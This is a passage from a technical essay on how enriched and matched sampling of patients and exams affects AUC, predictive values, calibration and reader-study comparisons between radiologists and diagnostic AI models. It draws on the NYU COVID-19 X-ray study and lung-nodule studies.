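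At an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. With 100 patients in each group, the top of the fraction is 0.19 + 3.71 + 7.96 = 11.86. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.034. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.

The table applies the formula to several samples. The reading times assume the 66 seconds per chest X-ray used earlier.

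| Sample | Event patients | Non-event patients | Standard error | Hours per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 consecutive exams, 5% event rate | 10 | 190 | 0.091 | 3.6 |
| 200 exams, equal groups | 100 | 100 | 0.034 | 3.6 |
| 300 exams, more non-event patients | 100 | 200 | 0.032 | 5.5 |
| 300 exams, equal groups | 150 | 150 | 0.028 | 5.5 |
| 500 exams, more non-event patients | 100 | 400 | 0.030 | 9.1 |
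| 2,000 consecutive exams, 5% event rate | 100 | 1,900 | 0.029 | 36 |

Splitting 200 exams equally between patients with and without the bad outcome cuts the standard error by more than 60% compared with reading 200 consecutive exams. Reading 2,000 consecutive exams gives a standard error only slightly lower than that of the 200-exam equal split, and reading 300 equally split exams lowers it a little further.

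The formula agrees well with the NYU results. For an AUC of 0.808 and 100 patients in each group, it gives a confidence interval of 0.748 to 0.868. Shamout and colleagues published an interval of 0.750 to 0.870 for their image model at 96 hours.

These standard errors account only for chance variation in which patients are sampled. The uncertainty in comparing radiologists with a model also depends on how much the radiologists differ from one another and how often the same patients are difficult for both the radiologists and the model.

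### The best ratio of event to non-event patients

With samples of this size, the formula at an AUC of 0.75 simplifies to roughly SE² = 0.080/n₁ + 0.0375/n₀, so an extra event patient reduces the standard error somewhat more than an extra non-event patient. The best split of 200 exams is 119 event patients and 81 non-event patients, but this lowers the standard error only to 0.0338, from 0.0344 with an equal split. This advantage comes from the formula's assumption that event patients' scores are more spread out. If both groups' scores were equally spread, equal numbers would be best. A 1:1 ratio is therefore a sensible default when reading time is the only constraint.

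The event patients often run out first. If there are only 100, the first term stays at 0.080/100 and the standard error cannot fall below 0.028, however many non-event patients the radiologists read. Going from 100 to 200 non-event patients lowers the standard error by 0.003, the next 100 lower it by 0.001, and the 100 after that by half that amount. Two non-event patients per event patient may be worth the reading time, but four rarely are. Adding non-event patients also brings the event rate closer to the clinic's, which could make the radiologists' behaviour more realistic.

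A sample drawn for one time window can give less precise results for a shorter one. The NYU team chose event patients by their outcome at 96 hours. In the full test set, 74 of the 156 exams with an event within 96 hours had it within the first 24, so the reader sample probably had around 47 event patients in the 24-hour analysis. That would explain why the confidence intervals at 24 hours are about one and a half times as wide as those at 96.

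The NYU study may not have needed enrichment. Its 96-hour event rate was 20%, which is not very rare, and its whole test set had 770 exams. Each radiologist could have read all of them in about 14 hours, though chest radiologists in New York may not have had that much time in 2020. Reading the full set would have lowered the standard error to 0.024 without changing the event rate.

### Sampling at each event time

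Epidemiologists often use a more elaborate scheme called nested case-control sampling. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, set out the steps. The investigators go through the events in order of time. At each one, they list the patients who are still under observation and have not yet had the event, and draw one or more of them at random for comparison. A patient drawn at hour 30 may go on to have the event at hour 80, and the same patient can come up twice. For testing a model, they advise keeping only one record per patient, and using the event record if there is one. (Holtman and colleagues use the same name for ordinary outcome-stratified sampling, so it is worth checking what a paper means by it.)

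The scheme suits studies with long and uneven follow-up, where many patients leave before investigators can tell whether they will have the event. But patients who stay under observation longer are more likely to be selected. Suppose three events occur at hours 10, 40 and 80, and the investigators draw one comparison patient each time, from 100, 80 and 50 candidates respectively. A patient observed throughout has a 4.2% chance of selection, while one who leaves at hour 20 has a 1% chance. If a hospital study stopped following patients at discharge, its comparison group would include too few patients who recovered quickly and went home.

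Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from a cohort of 4,377 Dutch women, 163 of whom developed breast cancer within ten years. They included one comparison woman per cancer and tested an existing risk model on each sample. The model's C-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.65 in the full cohort but 0.61 in the samples. Weighting each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection brought it back to 0.65. Drawing two comparison women per cancer made most estimates more precise.

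There is little reason to use this scheme for a 96-hour window in which every patient's outcome is known. Outcome-stratified sampling is simpler and gives every non-event patient the same chance of being selected.

### Case-cohort sampling

Case-cohort sampling starts with a random subcohort drawn from the whole source cohort, regardless of outcome. The investigators then add every event patient the draw missed. From 2,000 exams with 100 events, a 10% subcohort would contain 200 exams and about 10 events, and adding the other 90 makes 290 exams. For a single outcome and window, outcome-stratified sampling with 100 event patients and 190 non-event patients would give the same mix.

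One subcohort can serve as the comparison group for several outcomes, as Sanderson, Thompson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Derivation and assessment of risk prediction models using case-cohort data*. This would have suited the second NYU study, which scored intensive care, intubation and death separately. The subcohort is also a small unselected sample, so it shows directly how often radiologists call ordinary patients high-risk. But the radiologists must also interpret the event patients added for each outcome, and the C-index again needs weights.

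Sanderson and colleagues simulated the design on a cohort of 6,773 Icelandic men and found that the C-index had good precision when the subcohort was more than 40% of the cohort. A smaller subcohort may be enough when events are rarer. Heart disease was common in this cohort, with 1,827 events, and a 40% subcohort would include about 1,980 men without an event, or roughly one per event. At a 5% event rate, a subcohort of about 5% would give the same ratio.

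### Matching

Investigators sometimes match each event patient with one or more non-event patients of similar age, lesion size or severity. Matching on size prevents radiologists or the model from scoring well just because cancers tend to be bigger. However, it also removes real information about risk from the comparison, so scores fall more for whichever side relied more on size.

van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues (2017), in *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs*, show how large this effect can be. They took 62 malignant nodules, or small spots in the lung, from a Danish lung cancer screening trial and compared them with two groups of benign ones. One group of 120 was random, with an average size of 6 mm. The other group of 118 was chosen to be closer in size to the cancers, averaging 12 mm against the cancers' 15. Eleven readers rated every nodule, and so did the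 PanCan model, a statistical formula that combines nodule size with eight other facts about the nodule and the patient.

With random benign nodules, the model had an AUC of 0.932 and the readers averaged 0.910, a difference that was not statistically significant. With size-matched benign nodules, the model's AUC fell to 0.706 and the readers' average to 0.819, a significant difference. The cancers, readers and model were the same both times, so the choice of benign nodules alone turned a small lead for the model into a large one for the readers. The model's AUC fell further because PanCan depends heavily on nodule size. Size alone gave AUCs of 0.918 and 0.687, almost as good as the full formula. The readers could also use the nodule's edges and any distortion of the surrounding lung.

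Venkadesh, Setio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*, repeated the comparison with a neural network on nodules from the same trial. The network takes the scan itself as input, so it can use shape and texture as well as size. This time matching lowered both sides' scores by similar amounts. The network scored higher with and without matching, but neither difference was statistically significant. The table also includes *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation* (Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues, 2025), which compared the network with a version of PanCan (also known as the Brock model) on nodules found by chance in routine care.

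| Study and comparison | AUCs without matching | AUCs with size matching |
|---|---|---|
| van Riel and colleagues: PanCan against 11 readers | 0.932 against 0.910 | 0.706 against 0.819 |
| Venkadesh and colleagues: network against thoracic radiologists | 0.96 against 0.90 | 0.86 against 0.82 |
| Dinnessen and colleagues: network against PanCan | 0.89 against 0.86 | 0.78 against 0.58 |

(The abstract by Venkadesh and colleagues gives 175 nodules for the size-matched set and 177 for the random one. The figure captions in RSNA's *AI Predicts Lung Cancer Risk* (2021), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, give these totals the other way round. The captions are probably right, since they list 118 size-matched benign nodules, the same number as in the earlier study.)

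In the last row, matching increased the network's lead from 0.03 to 0.20. Dinnessen and colleagues also found that the network's scores correlated less strongly with nodule size (0.52) than PanCan's did (0.88). AuntMinnie's *DL algorithm estimates lung nodule cancer risk, reduces false positives*, a trade press report, describes another comparison, where a deep-learning model scored 0.79 and PanCan scored 0.60 after size matching.

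The unmatched comparison is more relevant to a screening programme, which sees nodules of all sizes. The matched comparison shows only whether radiologists or the model do better when nodule size can't help them. This can help a clinician decide what to do about a nodule that is already large enough to worry about, but papers should not report it as performance in the clinic.

Matching on a patient's overall risk is especially harmful. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues measured how much genetic information improved their breast cancer model. It raised the C-index by 10 percentage points in the full cohort. In unweighted samples, the apparent gain was 7 points without matching and only 4 when they matched women on the risk predicted from non-genetic factors. Matching also did not make most estimates more precise. Epidemiologists have long known of a related problem, called overmatching. *Methodologic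 considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* explains that if the matching factor is associated with the exposure under study, the comparison patients will have exposures similar to those of the event patients, which can hide a real effect.

For COVID-19 patients, the equivalent would be matching on oxygen levels. Patients with low oxygen tend to have more extensive pneumonia, so matching would remove much of the difference a radiologist can see between patients with and without the event. It might hurt a model less than a radiologist if the model also picks up signs of age or frailty, or more if the model mostly measures the extent of disease. Because no one can know beforehand which of the two matching will favour, the main comparison should use random non-event patients. Investigators can also add a second, matched group, as van Riel and colleagues did, though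 this requires more reading.

### Difficult exams and the FDA's guidance

Investigators can also enrich a sample with exams that are harder than usual, which the FDA calls a stress test. They define a difficult group, such as patients with small lesions, and sample a larger fraction of it. This makes sense when most exams reveal little because they are so easy that everyone gets them right. But if one side is better at difficult exams and the other at easy ones, the share of difficult exams in the sample can determine which side scores higher.

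The FDA's 2022 guidance permits both enrichment with abnormal exams and stress testing with difficult ones. The FDA asks companies to weigh the extent of enrichment against the biases it introduces, and warns that a stress test can exaggerate the benefit of software that helps most with difficult exams. These exams must come from the population in which doctors will use the software. For example, adding small polyps may be appropriate when testing software meant to find colon polyps of many sizes. The FDA does not recommend enriching a study with exams chosen by how the software performed on them.

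The guidance covers detection aids, so it does not apply to prognostic models or to software for diagnosis or triage. It is not binding, and "should" in it means only that the FDA recommends something.

The guidance dates from 2012 and was revised in 2020 and 2022. The FDA's website still listed the September 2022 version as final in July 2026, but the submission process around it could change. The agency received a petition dated 21 October 2025 that covers several classes of radiology software (AuntMinnie, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). The petition requests that certain detection, diagnosis and triage products be exempt from premarket notification (National Center for Health Research, *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation*, 2026). The guidance was written for those notifications, so fewer companies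 would have a reason to follow it if the FDA granted the exemption.

### Exams that someone got wrong

Selecting exams that the model got right biases the comparison in the model's favour. Selecting exams that the original radiologists got wrong does too, because the radiologists in the study, though different people, have similar training and tend to make similar mistakes. This second bias may be harder to notice because the selection looks like an ordinary search for difficult exams.

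Suppose the original radiologists, the study radiologists and the model each identify 75% of all event patients. Of the patients the original radiologists missed, the study radiologists identify 40% and the model 60%. For both to reach 75% overall, the study radiologists must identify 87% of the patients the original radiologists caught, and the model 80%. If the investigators then build a sample in which the original radiologists missed half the event patients instead of a quarter, the study radiologists' sensitivity falls to 63% and the model's to 70%. The model now leads by seven points only because the mix of patients changed.

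Oversampling false alarms has the same effect on specificity. Gallas and colleagues ran several reader studies of mammograms with similar cancer rates but chose the women without cancer differently. In some studies, most of these women had normal or benign results from their original readers. In others, almost all had been called back for further tests. At a cancer rate of about 26%, choosing women who had been called back lowered the new readers' specificity on digital mammograms from 0.59 to 0.41 and their AUC from 0.72 to 0.65. A model whose false alarms differed from the radiologists' would probably have lost less, and so looked better in comparison.

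Investigators can more safely define difficulty by something that neither the radiologists nor the model produced, such as lesion size or oxygen level before the X-ray. If they want to include exams that radiologists missed, perhaps to find out whether software could catch them, they should make those exams a separate stratum with a known sampling fraction and report the results separately. They should not call those results a comparison with radiologists in general.

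### What to record

With any sampling scheme, readers need to know how the sample relates to the source cohort. The study should therefore report the cohort's hospitals, dates, eligibility rules and exclusions, and how many patients with and without events were left. It should also define each stratum and give the number of patients in it and the number drawn. The FDA additionally asks for the types of scanner, the mix of lesion sizes and disease stages where relevant, and a comparison of the sample with the target population.

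The NYU study sampled about 64% (100 of 156) of the exams with an event within 96 hours and about 16% (100 of 614) of the others. These fractions are approximate because the team chose one exam per patient, while the totals count all exams. Recording the number of patients in each stratum would give the exact fractions. Investigators should also record any sampled exam they later replaced, for example because the image was unreadable, and how they chose the replacement.

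The last item is the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random draw. Anyone with the same cohort list, software and seed can repeat the draw and check that nobody swapped exams afterwards. This would help explain why the NYU image model's AUC was 0.808 on the reader sample but 0.738 on the full test set. The gap is about twice the standard error for 200 exams, and chance should cause less variation than usual here because the sample included roughly two-thirds of the event exams in the test set. Choosing one exam per patient may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to say without the details of the draw.

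Investigators can check whether they have drawn an unlucky sample. *Evaluation of a prediction model for colorectal cancer* repeated its random selection of blood tests ten times with different seeds to see whether the results held. Radiologists cannot read ten samples, but the model can score the whole cohort, so investigators can draw a thousand samples by computer and see whether the model's AUC in the chosen one is unusual. They should fix the seed for the real sample before they see any of the model's scores. Otherwise they could try several seeds and keep the sample that gives the result they want.

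## Which scores change when the sample is enriched

We assume for now that radiologists would rate each exam the same way whatever else was in the set, as a trained model with fixed settings does. The effect of enrichment on the scores is then purely arithmetic.

### Scores that keep their expected values

Sensitivity depends only on event patients. If a radiologist would flag 70% of the event patients in the source cohort, the radiologist should flag about 70% of a random sample of those event patients, no matter how many non-event patients are in the study. Specificity works the same way for non-event patients.

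The AUC uses both groups, but it compares one event patient with one non-event patient at a time. Random sampling within each group gives every such pair the same chance of entering the study, so enrichment doesn't change the expected share of correctly ranked pairs. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) describes the AUC as having the same probabilistic meaning whatever the balance between the groups. This holds on average over many possible samples, but the AUC in any one sample can still be higher or lower by chance.

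Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested enrichment using data from 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 289 of whom (22%) had one. They kept all 289 and added the same number of randomly chosen patients without a clot, which raised the event rate to 50%. They repeated this 100 times, then tried larger comparison groups. The D-dimer blood test was abnormal in 62% of all the patients without a clot and in 61% of those in the equal-sized samples. Among patients with a clot, it was abnormal in 94% of both the full group and the samples, because every sample included all of these patients.

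The predictive values, however, changed. In the full cohort, 30% of patients with an abnormal D-dimer had a clot. In the equal-sized samples, the raw counts were 271 of 449, or 60%. Biesheuvel and colleagues recovered the 30% figure only by using the sampling fraction.

Any score calculated only from sensitivity and specificity also stays the same when the sample is enriched. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists balanced accuracy (the average of the two), Youden's index (their sum minus 1) and the positive likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate).

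Enrichment leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged only if the threshold is a fixed score. If investigators instead classify the top 20% of patients in the study as high risk, enrichment changes both. In a study where half the patients have the event, the top 20% can include at most 40% of those who have it. In a clinic with a 5% event rate, the top 20% could include all of them.

### Predictive values, accuracy and net benefit

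Suppose a hypothetical radiologist has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 patients at a 5% event rate, the radiologist flags 35 of the 50 event patients and 190 of the 950 non-event patients. Of the 225 flagged patients, 35 have the event, so the PPV is 16%. Among 1,000 patients at a 50% event rate, the same radiologist flags 350 of the 500 event patients and 100 of the 500 non-event patients, so the PPV is 78%.

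The table adds an invented model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%. The middle column uses the event rate of the NYU test set at 96 hours. Each cell gives the radiologist's score first and the model's second.

| Score | 50% event rate | 20.3% event rate | 5% event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70%, 85% | 70%, 85% | 70%, 85% |
| Specificity | 80%, 70% | 80%, 70% | 80%, 70% |
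| PPV | 78%, 74% | 47%, 42% | 16%, 13% |
| NPV | 73%, 82% | 91%, 95% | 98%, 99% |
| Accuracy | 75%, 78% | 78%, 73% | 80%, 71% |
| Net benefit per 100 patients | 32.5, 38.8 | 10.2, 11.3 | −1.3, −2.9 |

The PPVs fall steeply from left to right, but the radiologist's is always higher. The odds of the event after a positive answer equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the event rate. This ratio is 3.5 for the radiologist and 2.8 for the model, so the radiologist has the higher PPV in any clinic where these operating points hold. By the same reasoning, the model always has the higher NPV. An enriched study can therefore show which of the two has the higher PPV and which has the higher NPV, even though the values themselves are wrong for the clinic.

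Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a reader or model classifies correctly, is more misleading because enrichment can change which of the two scores higher. The model classifies 15 percentage points more of the event patients correctly than the radiologist does, but 10 points fewer of the non-event patients. Its accuracy is therefore higher than the radiologist's only when the event rate is above 40%. A study with equal numbers of event and non-event patients would put the model ahead, although the model would make more mistakes than the radiologist in almost any real clinic.

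Missing an event is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so making fewer mistakes isn't necessarily better. *Net benefit* accounts for this by multiplying the number of false alarms by a weight and subtracting the result from the number of event patients flagged. Suppose a hospital would accept four false alarms to catch one event patient. Each false alarm then counts as a quarter, and any patient whose risk is above 20% is worth acting on. At a 50% event rate, the radiologist flags 35 event patients and 10 non-event patients out of every 100, which gives a net benefit of 35 − 10/4 = 32.5.

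In the enriched sample, flagging everyone would score 50 − 50/4 = 37.5. The hospital therefore seems better off acting on every patient than following the radiologist, since even the patients the radiologist doesn't flag have a 27% risk. At a 20.3% event rate, following the radiologist is much better than flagging everyone (10.2 against 0.4) or flagging no one, which always scores zero. At 5%, flagging no one is best, because even the flagged patients have a risk of only 16%. The radiologist's sensitivity and specificity were the same at all three event rates.

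The choice between the radiologist and the model also depends on the event rate. With this weight, the model has the higher net benefit when the event rate is above about 14%, and the radiologist does when it is lower. Investigators therefore can't tell directly from an enriched sample which is more useful to a hospital.

### PR AUC

The NYU image model had a PR AUC of 0.439 at 96 hours on the full test set and 0.789 on the reader sample. A model with no predictive value would have had a PR AUC of about 0.20 on the full test set and 0.50 on the reader sample. Shamout and colleagues attribute the large difference to the change in the balance between patients with and without bad outcomes.

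By a rough calculation, enrichment alone would explain most of the rise in PR AUC. The calculation uses two bell curves of equal width, one for the scores of patients with events and one for those without, spaced to give the model's test-set AUC of 0.738. The PR AUC should then be about 0.43 at an event rate of 20.3%, close to the published figure, and about 0.73 at 50%. The rest of the rise is consistent with the model's higher AUC of 0.808 on the reader sample, which would give a PR AUC of about 0.80 at the 50% event rate.

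Comparing the radiologists' PR AUC with the model's on the same 200 exams avoids most of this problem, but which one scores higher can still depend on the event rate. Suppose a radiologist and a model both give only yes-or-no answers. The radiologist flags 30% of event patients and 1% of non-event patients, while the model flags 80% and 30%.

| | AUC | PR AUC at 50% event rate | PR AUC at 5% event rate |
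|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious radiologist | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Model | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The radiologist's few positive answers are nearly always right at a 50% event rate and still mostly right at 5%. The model's false alarms barely lower its PPV when half the patients have the event, but they far outnumber the true positives when few do. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* explains that the PR AUC gives more weight to performance among the patients with the highest scores, and rejects the common belief that it is always the better measure when one group is small. The PR AUC also changes with the event rate, which is desirable in some contexts but not in others.

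The PR AUC is mostly unhelpful in an enriched study. People often choose it because the outcome is rare and they want a score that reflects how many flagged patients are false alarms. Enrichment removes the rarity, so the unadjusted PR AUC applies to a clinic where half the patients deteriorate.

### Calibration

A model whose risks are accurate in the clinic will seem to underestimate risk in an enriched sample. At every level of stated risk, outcome-stratified sampling multiplies the odds of the event by the sampling fraction for event patients divided by the fraction for non-event patients. The NYU study's sampling fractions were about 64% and 16%, which raised the odds about 3.9 times. In the reader sample, about 30% of patients with a true risk of 10% would have the event, as would about half of those with a true risk of 20%.

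The distortion grows as the outcome gets rarer. Enriching a sample from a 5% event rate to equal numbers of patients with and without the event multiplies the odds by 19, so a true risk of 10% becomes an observed frequency of 68%.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested the opposite shift, from balanced development data to imbalanced test sets, on 30 medical image classification tasks. One group in the test sets was up to ten times as large as the other, and calibration error generally increased with the imbalance.

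Investigators should therefore assess calibration on the source cohort, as Shamout and colleagues did. They trained a version of their model to estimate how a patient's risk builds up over eight days. They divided the test-set patients into ten groups by predicted risk, compared the predictions with the observed frequencies, and judged the model to be well calibrated. The same model would have appeared miscalibrated on the 200 exams in the reader sample.

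A model that overestimates risk in an enriched sample will probably overestimate it by more in the clinic, where bad outcomes are rarer. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the software tended to overestimate the chance of cancer at higher scores, even though half the lesions in the set were malignant.

### Sampling on one time window and scoring another

Enrichment does not bias the AUC only if the sampled patients with the outcome, and those without it, still represent the same groups in the source cohort. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, warns that the ordinary AUC can otherwise be "severely biased". Matching is the usual example, but the bias can also arise when investigators draw both groups at random and then analyse a second outcome.

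The NYU team drew its reader sample according to whether patients deteriorated within 96 hours, and calculated AUCs for 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours. At 96 hours, the event and non-event groups are each random samples of the patients they represent. At 24 hours, the event group is still a random sample, because someone who deteriorated after ten hours had the same chance of selection as someone who deteriorated after 90. But the non-event group is not, because it combines patients who deteriorated between 24 and 96 hours, who had about a 64% chance of selection, with patients who had no event within 96 hours, who had about a 16% chance.

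| Exams | Test set | Reader sample (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Event within 24 hours | 74 | 47.4 |
| Event between 24 and 96 hours | 82 | 52.6 |
| No event within 96 hours | 614 | 100 |
| Later deteriorators as a share of the 24-hour non-event group | 12% | 34% |

The later deteriorators are probably the hardest non-event patients to get right, because they are about to become seriously ill and may already look it. The reader sample has almost three times the proper share of them.

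The 24-hour AUC is a weighted average of two easier-to-understand AUCs. Let L be the chance that the model ranks a patient with an event in the first 24 hours above a later deteriorator, and R the chance that it ranks such a patient above someone with no event within 96 hours. The weights are the shares of the two kinds of non-event patients. The image model's 24-hour AUC was 0.695 on the test set and 0.642 on the reader sample, which gives two equations:

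0.118 L + 0.882 R = 0.695

0.345 L + 0.655 R = 0.642

The solution is L = 0.49 and R = 0.72. On these figures, the model was reasonably good at separating patients who would deteriorate within a day from those who would not deteriorate at all (R), but no better than chance at predicting who would deteriorate first (L). This makes sense because a single X-ray may show how much of the lung is affected but not how fast the disease is progressing.

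This is only an illustration, and Shamout and colleagues did not publish such a calculation. It treats the two AUCs as exact, but the 95% confidence interval for the reader sample is 0.554 to 0.734, and putting the ends of that interval into the equations gives values of L from 0.15 to 0.85. The test-set AUC is also based on 832 images, while the weights are based on 770 exams, and the reader sample used only one exam per patient.

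The other time windows provide a partial check. With a longer window, the non-event group includes fewer patients who deteriorate after the window ends, so the distortion should shrink.

| Time window | Later deteriorators in the non-event group: test set, reader sample | Image model AUC: test set, reader sample | Clinical-variables model AUC: test set, reader sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12%, 34% | 0.695, 0.642 | 0.747, 0.704 |
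| 48 hours | 8%, 26% | 0.716, 0.701 | 0.739, 0.719 |
| 72 hours | 4%, 14% | 0.717, 0.751 | 0.750, 0.750 |
| 96 hours | 0%, 0% | 0.738, 0.808 | 0.770, 0.787 |

Both models did worse on the reader sample than on the test set at 24 hours, and the difference shrank and then reversed as the window grew. We would expect this pattern from oversampling patients who deteriorated later, if the sample also happened to be somewhat easy for the models. The pattern is not strong evidence for that explanation, because both models scored the same patients and the four windows overlap. The 96-hour row shows that other factors can also change an AUC substantially, since the sampling scheme gives no reason to expect the image model's gain of 0.07.

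Specificity has the same weakness. Suppose a radiologist keeps 80% of the patients without any event out of the high-risk group, but only 50% of those who deteriorate after 24 hours. The radiologist's 24-hour specificity would be 76% in the test set and 70% in the reader sample.

Shamout and colleagues write that they oversampled to get enough patients with an event within 24 hours, the rarest outcome. Drawing from the 74 exams in that group would have done this better. But it would have distorted the 96-hour results instead, because too many of the patients with an event within 96 hours would have been early deteriorators. A study that needs several windows should sample separately from early deteriorators, later deteriorators and patients with no event, and record the fraction sampled from each group so that weights can restore the proper mix.

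The same thing happens with composite outcomes. If investigators sample on "intubation, intensive care or death" and then score only deaths, patients who survived intensive care count as non-events, and the sample has too many of them. These patients are also presumably among the hardest survivors to tell apart from those who died.

### Who gains from the distortion

The distortion lowers each side's 24-hour AUC by R − L for that side multiplied by the change in the share of later deteriorators, which is 0.227 here. R − L measures how much harder the later deteriorators are for that side than the other non-event patients. If R − L is the same for the radiologists and the model, both AUCs fall by the same amount and the comparison is still fair. Otherwise, the comparison favors the side with the smaller R − L.

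It is hard to guess which applied at NYU. The model gave a separate probability for each window, which the radiologists apparently could not do. That ought to favour the model, although an L of 0.49 suggests that it learned little about timing. But radiologists might recognise lungs so badly affected that the patient will probably need intensive care within hours. That would help them tell patients who deteriorate early from those who deteriorate later, and oversampling the later group would then harm their score less.

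We can't solve the equations for the radiologists because they read only the reader sample, but we can see how much their unknown L matters. Their averaged ratings had an AUC of 0.642 at 24 hours, the same as the model's.

| If the radiologists' L was | Their 24-hour AUC with the test set's mix would be | The model's was |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.708 | 0.695 |
| 0.50 | 0.691 | 0.695 |
| 0.55 | 0.674 | 0.695 |

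The tie at 24 hours could therefore have been a slight lead for either side in an unselected set. None of these differences is large compared with the sampling error, so the distortion doesn't overturn the NYU result. It could matter much more in a larger study, where a difference of 0.02 might be statistically significant. Huang notes that the established significance tests for comparing two AUCs on the same patients assume random sampling from each group, so they don't apply when the sampling is biased.

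Scoring the model on both sets exposes this kind of problem. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, a mammography study with 14 readers, also calculated the software's AUC on all the exams the reader sample was drawn from. This could help reveal a badly drawn reader sample. But the source sets were also enriched, with cancer rates of 14 to 30%, so they couldn't give realistic predictive values for ordinary screening.

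### Spectrum effects

Oversampling patients who later deteriorate produces a *spectrum effect*, a change in sensitivity or specificity caused by a different mix of patients within a group. Suppose that, among a clinic's patients who later deteriorate, half have severe disease on the X-ray and half have mild disease. A radiologist identifies 95% of the severe cases and 45% of the mild ones, while a model identifies 80% and 60%. Both have a sensitivity of 70%. In a sample where 80% of the patients who later deteriorate have severe disease, the radiologist's sensitivity rises to 85% and the model's to only 76%.

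Random sampling within each outcome group preserves that group's mix of patients, but many studies recruit the two groups separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that the patients with the disease are then typically "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the others are the healthiest of the healthy, which inflates specificity. The paper extends this warning to AI, because a test that compares clearly diseased patients with clearly healthy ones leaves out the conditions that mimic the disease.

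The best-known evidence comes from comparing published studies of the same test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of 184 studies in which these designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio can triple without a large change in sensitivity or specificity. It is 16 for a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and 48 for a test with 87.4% for both. The fivefold average that Holtman and colleagues cite is much less certain. It comes from only five studies with severe cases and healthy controls, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.

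Later work mostly points the same way, with exceptions. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that separate recruitment and the severity of disease affect accuracy, and that effects on sensitivity were generally stronger than those on specificity. Three more recent meta-analyses compared the designs directly:

| Meta-analysis | Separately recruited or healthy controls | Comparison |
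|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, IgM antibody tests | Sensitivity 93.1%, specificity 99.3% | Full or partial cohort designs: 83.2%, 96.1% |
| *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* | Included in the main analysis | Without four such studies: 80%, 99%; no material change overall |
| *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* | Healthy controls: 89%, 93% | Controls with other diseases: 95%, 96% |

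For the chikungunya IgM tests, the difference between designs was large and in the expected direction. For the IgG tests, which detect a different antibody, only specificity differed significantly between designs. The tuberculosis analysis had only five studies left after the exclusions, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

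In the third meta-analysis, which covers AI for a bone disease of the hip, the software did better when the controls had other diseases than when they were healthy, which appears to contradict the theory. But the two sets of studies probably differed in other ways too, such as the software or the stage of the disease, because their sensitivity differed by six points. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease, so the choice of controls can't directly affect it at a fixed threshold. With eight studies in one group and four in the other, there is no good way to separate these explanations. Nearly all such evidence has this weakness, since researchers compare different studies instead of drawing two kinds of sample from one cohort.

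A change in the mix of cases matters to a comparison of radiologists with a model if it hurts one side more than the other. Meta-analyses of a single test can't show whether it does. The comparison on size-matched lung nodules described earlier is better evidence, because the same readers and model assessed both sets of benign nodules, and the side that scored higher with one set scored lower with the other.

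Spectrum effects also limit when the arithmetic in the first table applies. Recalculating a PPV for a 5% event rate assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is reasonable if the sample came from a cohort with that event rate, but riskier for a different hospital or a later year. Across published accuracy studies, sensitivity tends to be higher and specificity lower where the disease is more common, probably because the patients there are also sicker.

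Both the event rate and the patients changed when the NYU team ran an early version of the model silently in May and June 2020. Only 38 of the 375 exams (10.1%) were followed by an event within 96 hours, half the rate in the main test set. The PR AUC was 0.289, down from 0.365 in the evaluation before deployment, and the AUC fell from 0.748 to 0.717. The PR AUC would have fallen with the event rate even if the model had ranked patients just as well. The event rate alone can't explain the drop in AUC, which reflects either a different mix of patients and treatments or chance. With so few events, chance could account for all of it.

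## How radiologists read when bad outcomes are common

A model with fixed settings gives an X-ray the same score whatever else is in the set, but a radiologist's score may change. A *prevalence effect* is a change in readers' decisions caused by how common positive exams are, or how common readers believe they are. A *laboratory effect* is any difference between readers' performance in a study and their performance on the same exams in clinical work. It can come from a prevalence effect, missing patient information, or knowing that a mistake will harm nobody.

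### A moved threshold or a changed ability

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements made on uncertain evidence, separates changes in a reader's threshold for calling an exam positive from changes in the reader's ability to distinguish event patients from non-event patients. Suppose every exam leaves the reader with an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from non-event patients form a bell curve, and those from event patients form a second, overlapping bell curve further up the scale. The reader calls an exam positive if the impression is above the threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the reader can tell the groups apart.

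| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 1.5, strict threshold | 50% | 93% | 0.86 |
| d′ of 1.5, looser threshold | 84% | 69% | 0.86 |
| d′ of 1.0, looser threshold | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |

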